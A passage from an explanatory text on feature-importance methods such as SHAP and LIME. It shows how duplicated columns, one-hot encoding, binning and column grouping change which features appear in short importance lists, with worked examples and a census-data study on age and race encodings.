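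| Effect of 1a and 1b in the model | Scores of 1a and 1b | Scores of 2 and 3 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 2.5 each | 1a, and either 2 or 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2.5 each | 2 and 3 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 each | 2 and 3 |

All three models make the same prediction for every real input. In the last two, the information that ranked first is no longer on the list because neither copy scores high enough on its own. LIME gives the same lists if each column is present in half the training data. With four columns, its default kernel width is 1.5, and features 2 and 3 score 2.78.

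The training method affects which row applies. A lasso tends to produce the first row, and ridge regression produces the last. With conditional scores, the copies share the credit equally in every row.

Copies can also take up too many places on the list. If the effect of feature 1 were 8 instead of 3, an equal split would give each copy a score of 4, and both places would go to the same information.

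### Bins and categories

Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but most tables contain encodings with a similar effect. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with a yes/no column for each category. In the freight data, 38 of the 47 features were columns for individual destination countries, so "destination" could appear several times in a top five, or its importance could be split among so many columns that none of them appeared.

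Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested such choices on census data for 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then replaced exact ages with age bands and retrained it. Age became less important as the bands became wider. For people whose most important feature had been age, it often fell by three to five places, which is enough to remove it from a short list. The largest shifts were about 20 places, so the ranking must count one-hot columns separately, because the data have only eight features.

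For example, suppose risk falls by 0.01 per year of age and the average applicant is 45. A 25-year-old then gets an age score of 0.20. If the model receives only the age band "under 50", and applicants in that band are 36 on average, the score is 0.09. A debt score of 0.15 would therefore rank below age when the model uses exact ages, but above it when the model uses bands.

Hwang and colleagues also changed how the data recorded race. When they kept one racial category and merged all the others, the average importance of race fell in every version, and race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Merging White people with Black or Asian people into a single category could bring the importance of race close to zero.

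Because the model was retrained for each encoding, these results combine changes in the model with changes in how SHAP scores its features. A model that sees only two age bands cannot treat a 25-year-old differently from a 45-year-old if both fall in the same band, so a lower score for age is partly an accurate description of a different model. The result is therefore a weaker criticism of SHAP, but it still matters to anyone who uses a short list to check for discrimination, because an auditor who sees that race is missing from the list needs to know which categories the model received.

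### Grouping related columns

One remedy is to treat related columns as a single feature, so that a mask keeps or removes the whole group and the group gets one score. In the table of copies, the group of 1a and 1b scores 3 in every row, so it ranks first however the model divides the effect between the two columns. Grouping also removes this source of disagreement between retrained models.

Hwang and colleagues instead added up the scores of the one-hot columns to measure the total importance of race. Adding the scores gives the same result as grouping the columns if no interaction involves more than two columns, but the results can differ otherwise. Suppose f = 6·z1a·z1b·z2, where columns 1a and 1b encode feature 1. Each column has a Shapley value of 2, so adding gives feature 1 a total of 4 and feature 2 a total of 2. If 1a and 1b are grouped as one player, each feature gets 3. Adding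 can therefore favour a feature just because it is encoded in more columns.

Laberge and colleagues needed scores for whole categorical features in the census example, where encoding turned 12 features into 41 columns. The standard `shap` version of Tree SHAP did not support this, so they used Partition-TreeSHAP. For a model of house prices, they avoided the problem by training on only one feature from each strongly correlated pair. Dropping the other feature makes the list easier to read, but it also changes the model, and the feature they kept may represent several others.

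Monthly and annual income clearly belong in one group, as do the columns for different countries. Whether to group the perimeter and area of a cell nucleus is less clear, because a doctor may want to know which of them the model uses. A group with enough features can also reach the top of any list. If an analyst combines income, savings, debt and late payments under "finances", that group will probably rank first for most applicants, and a refused applicant will learn little from it.
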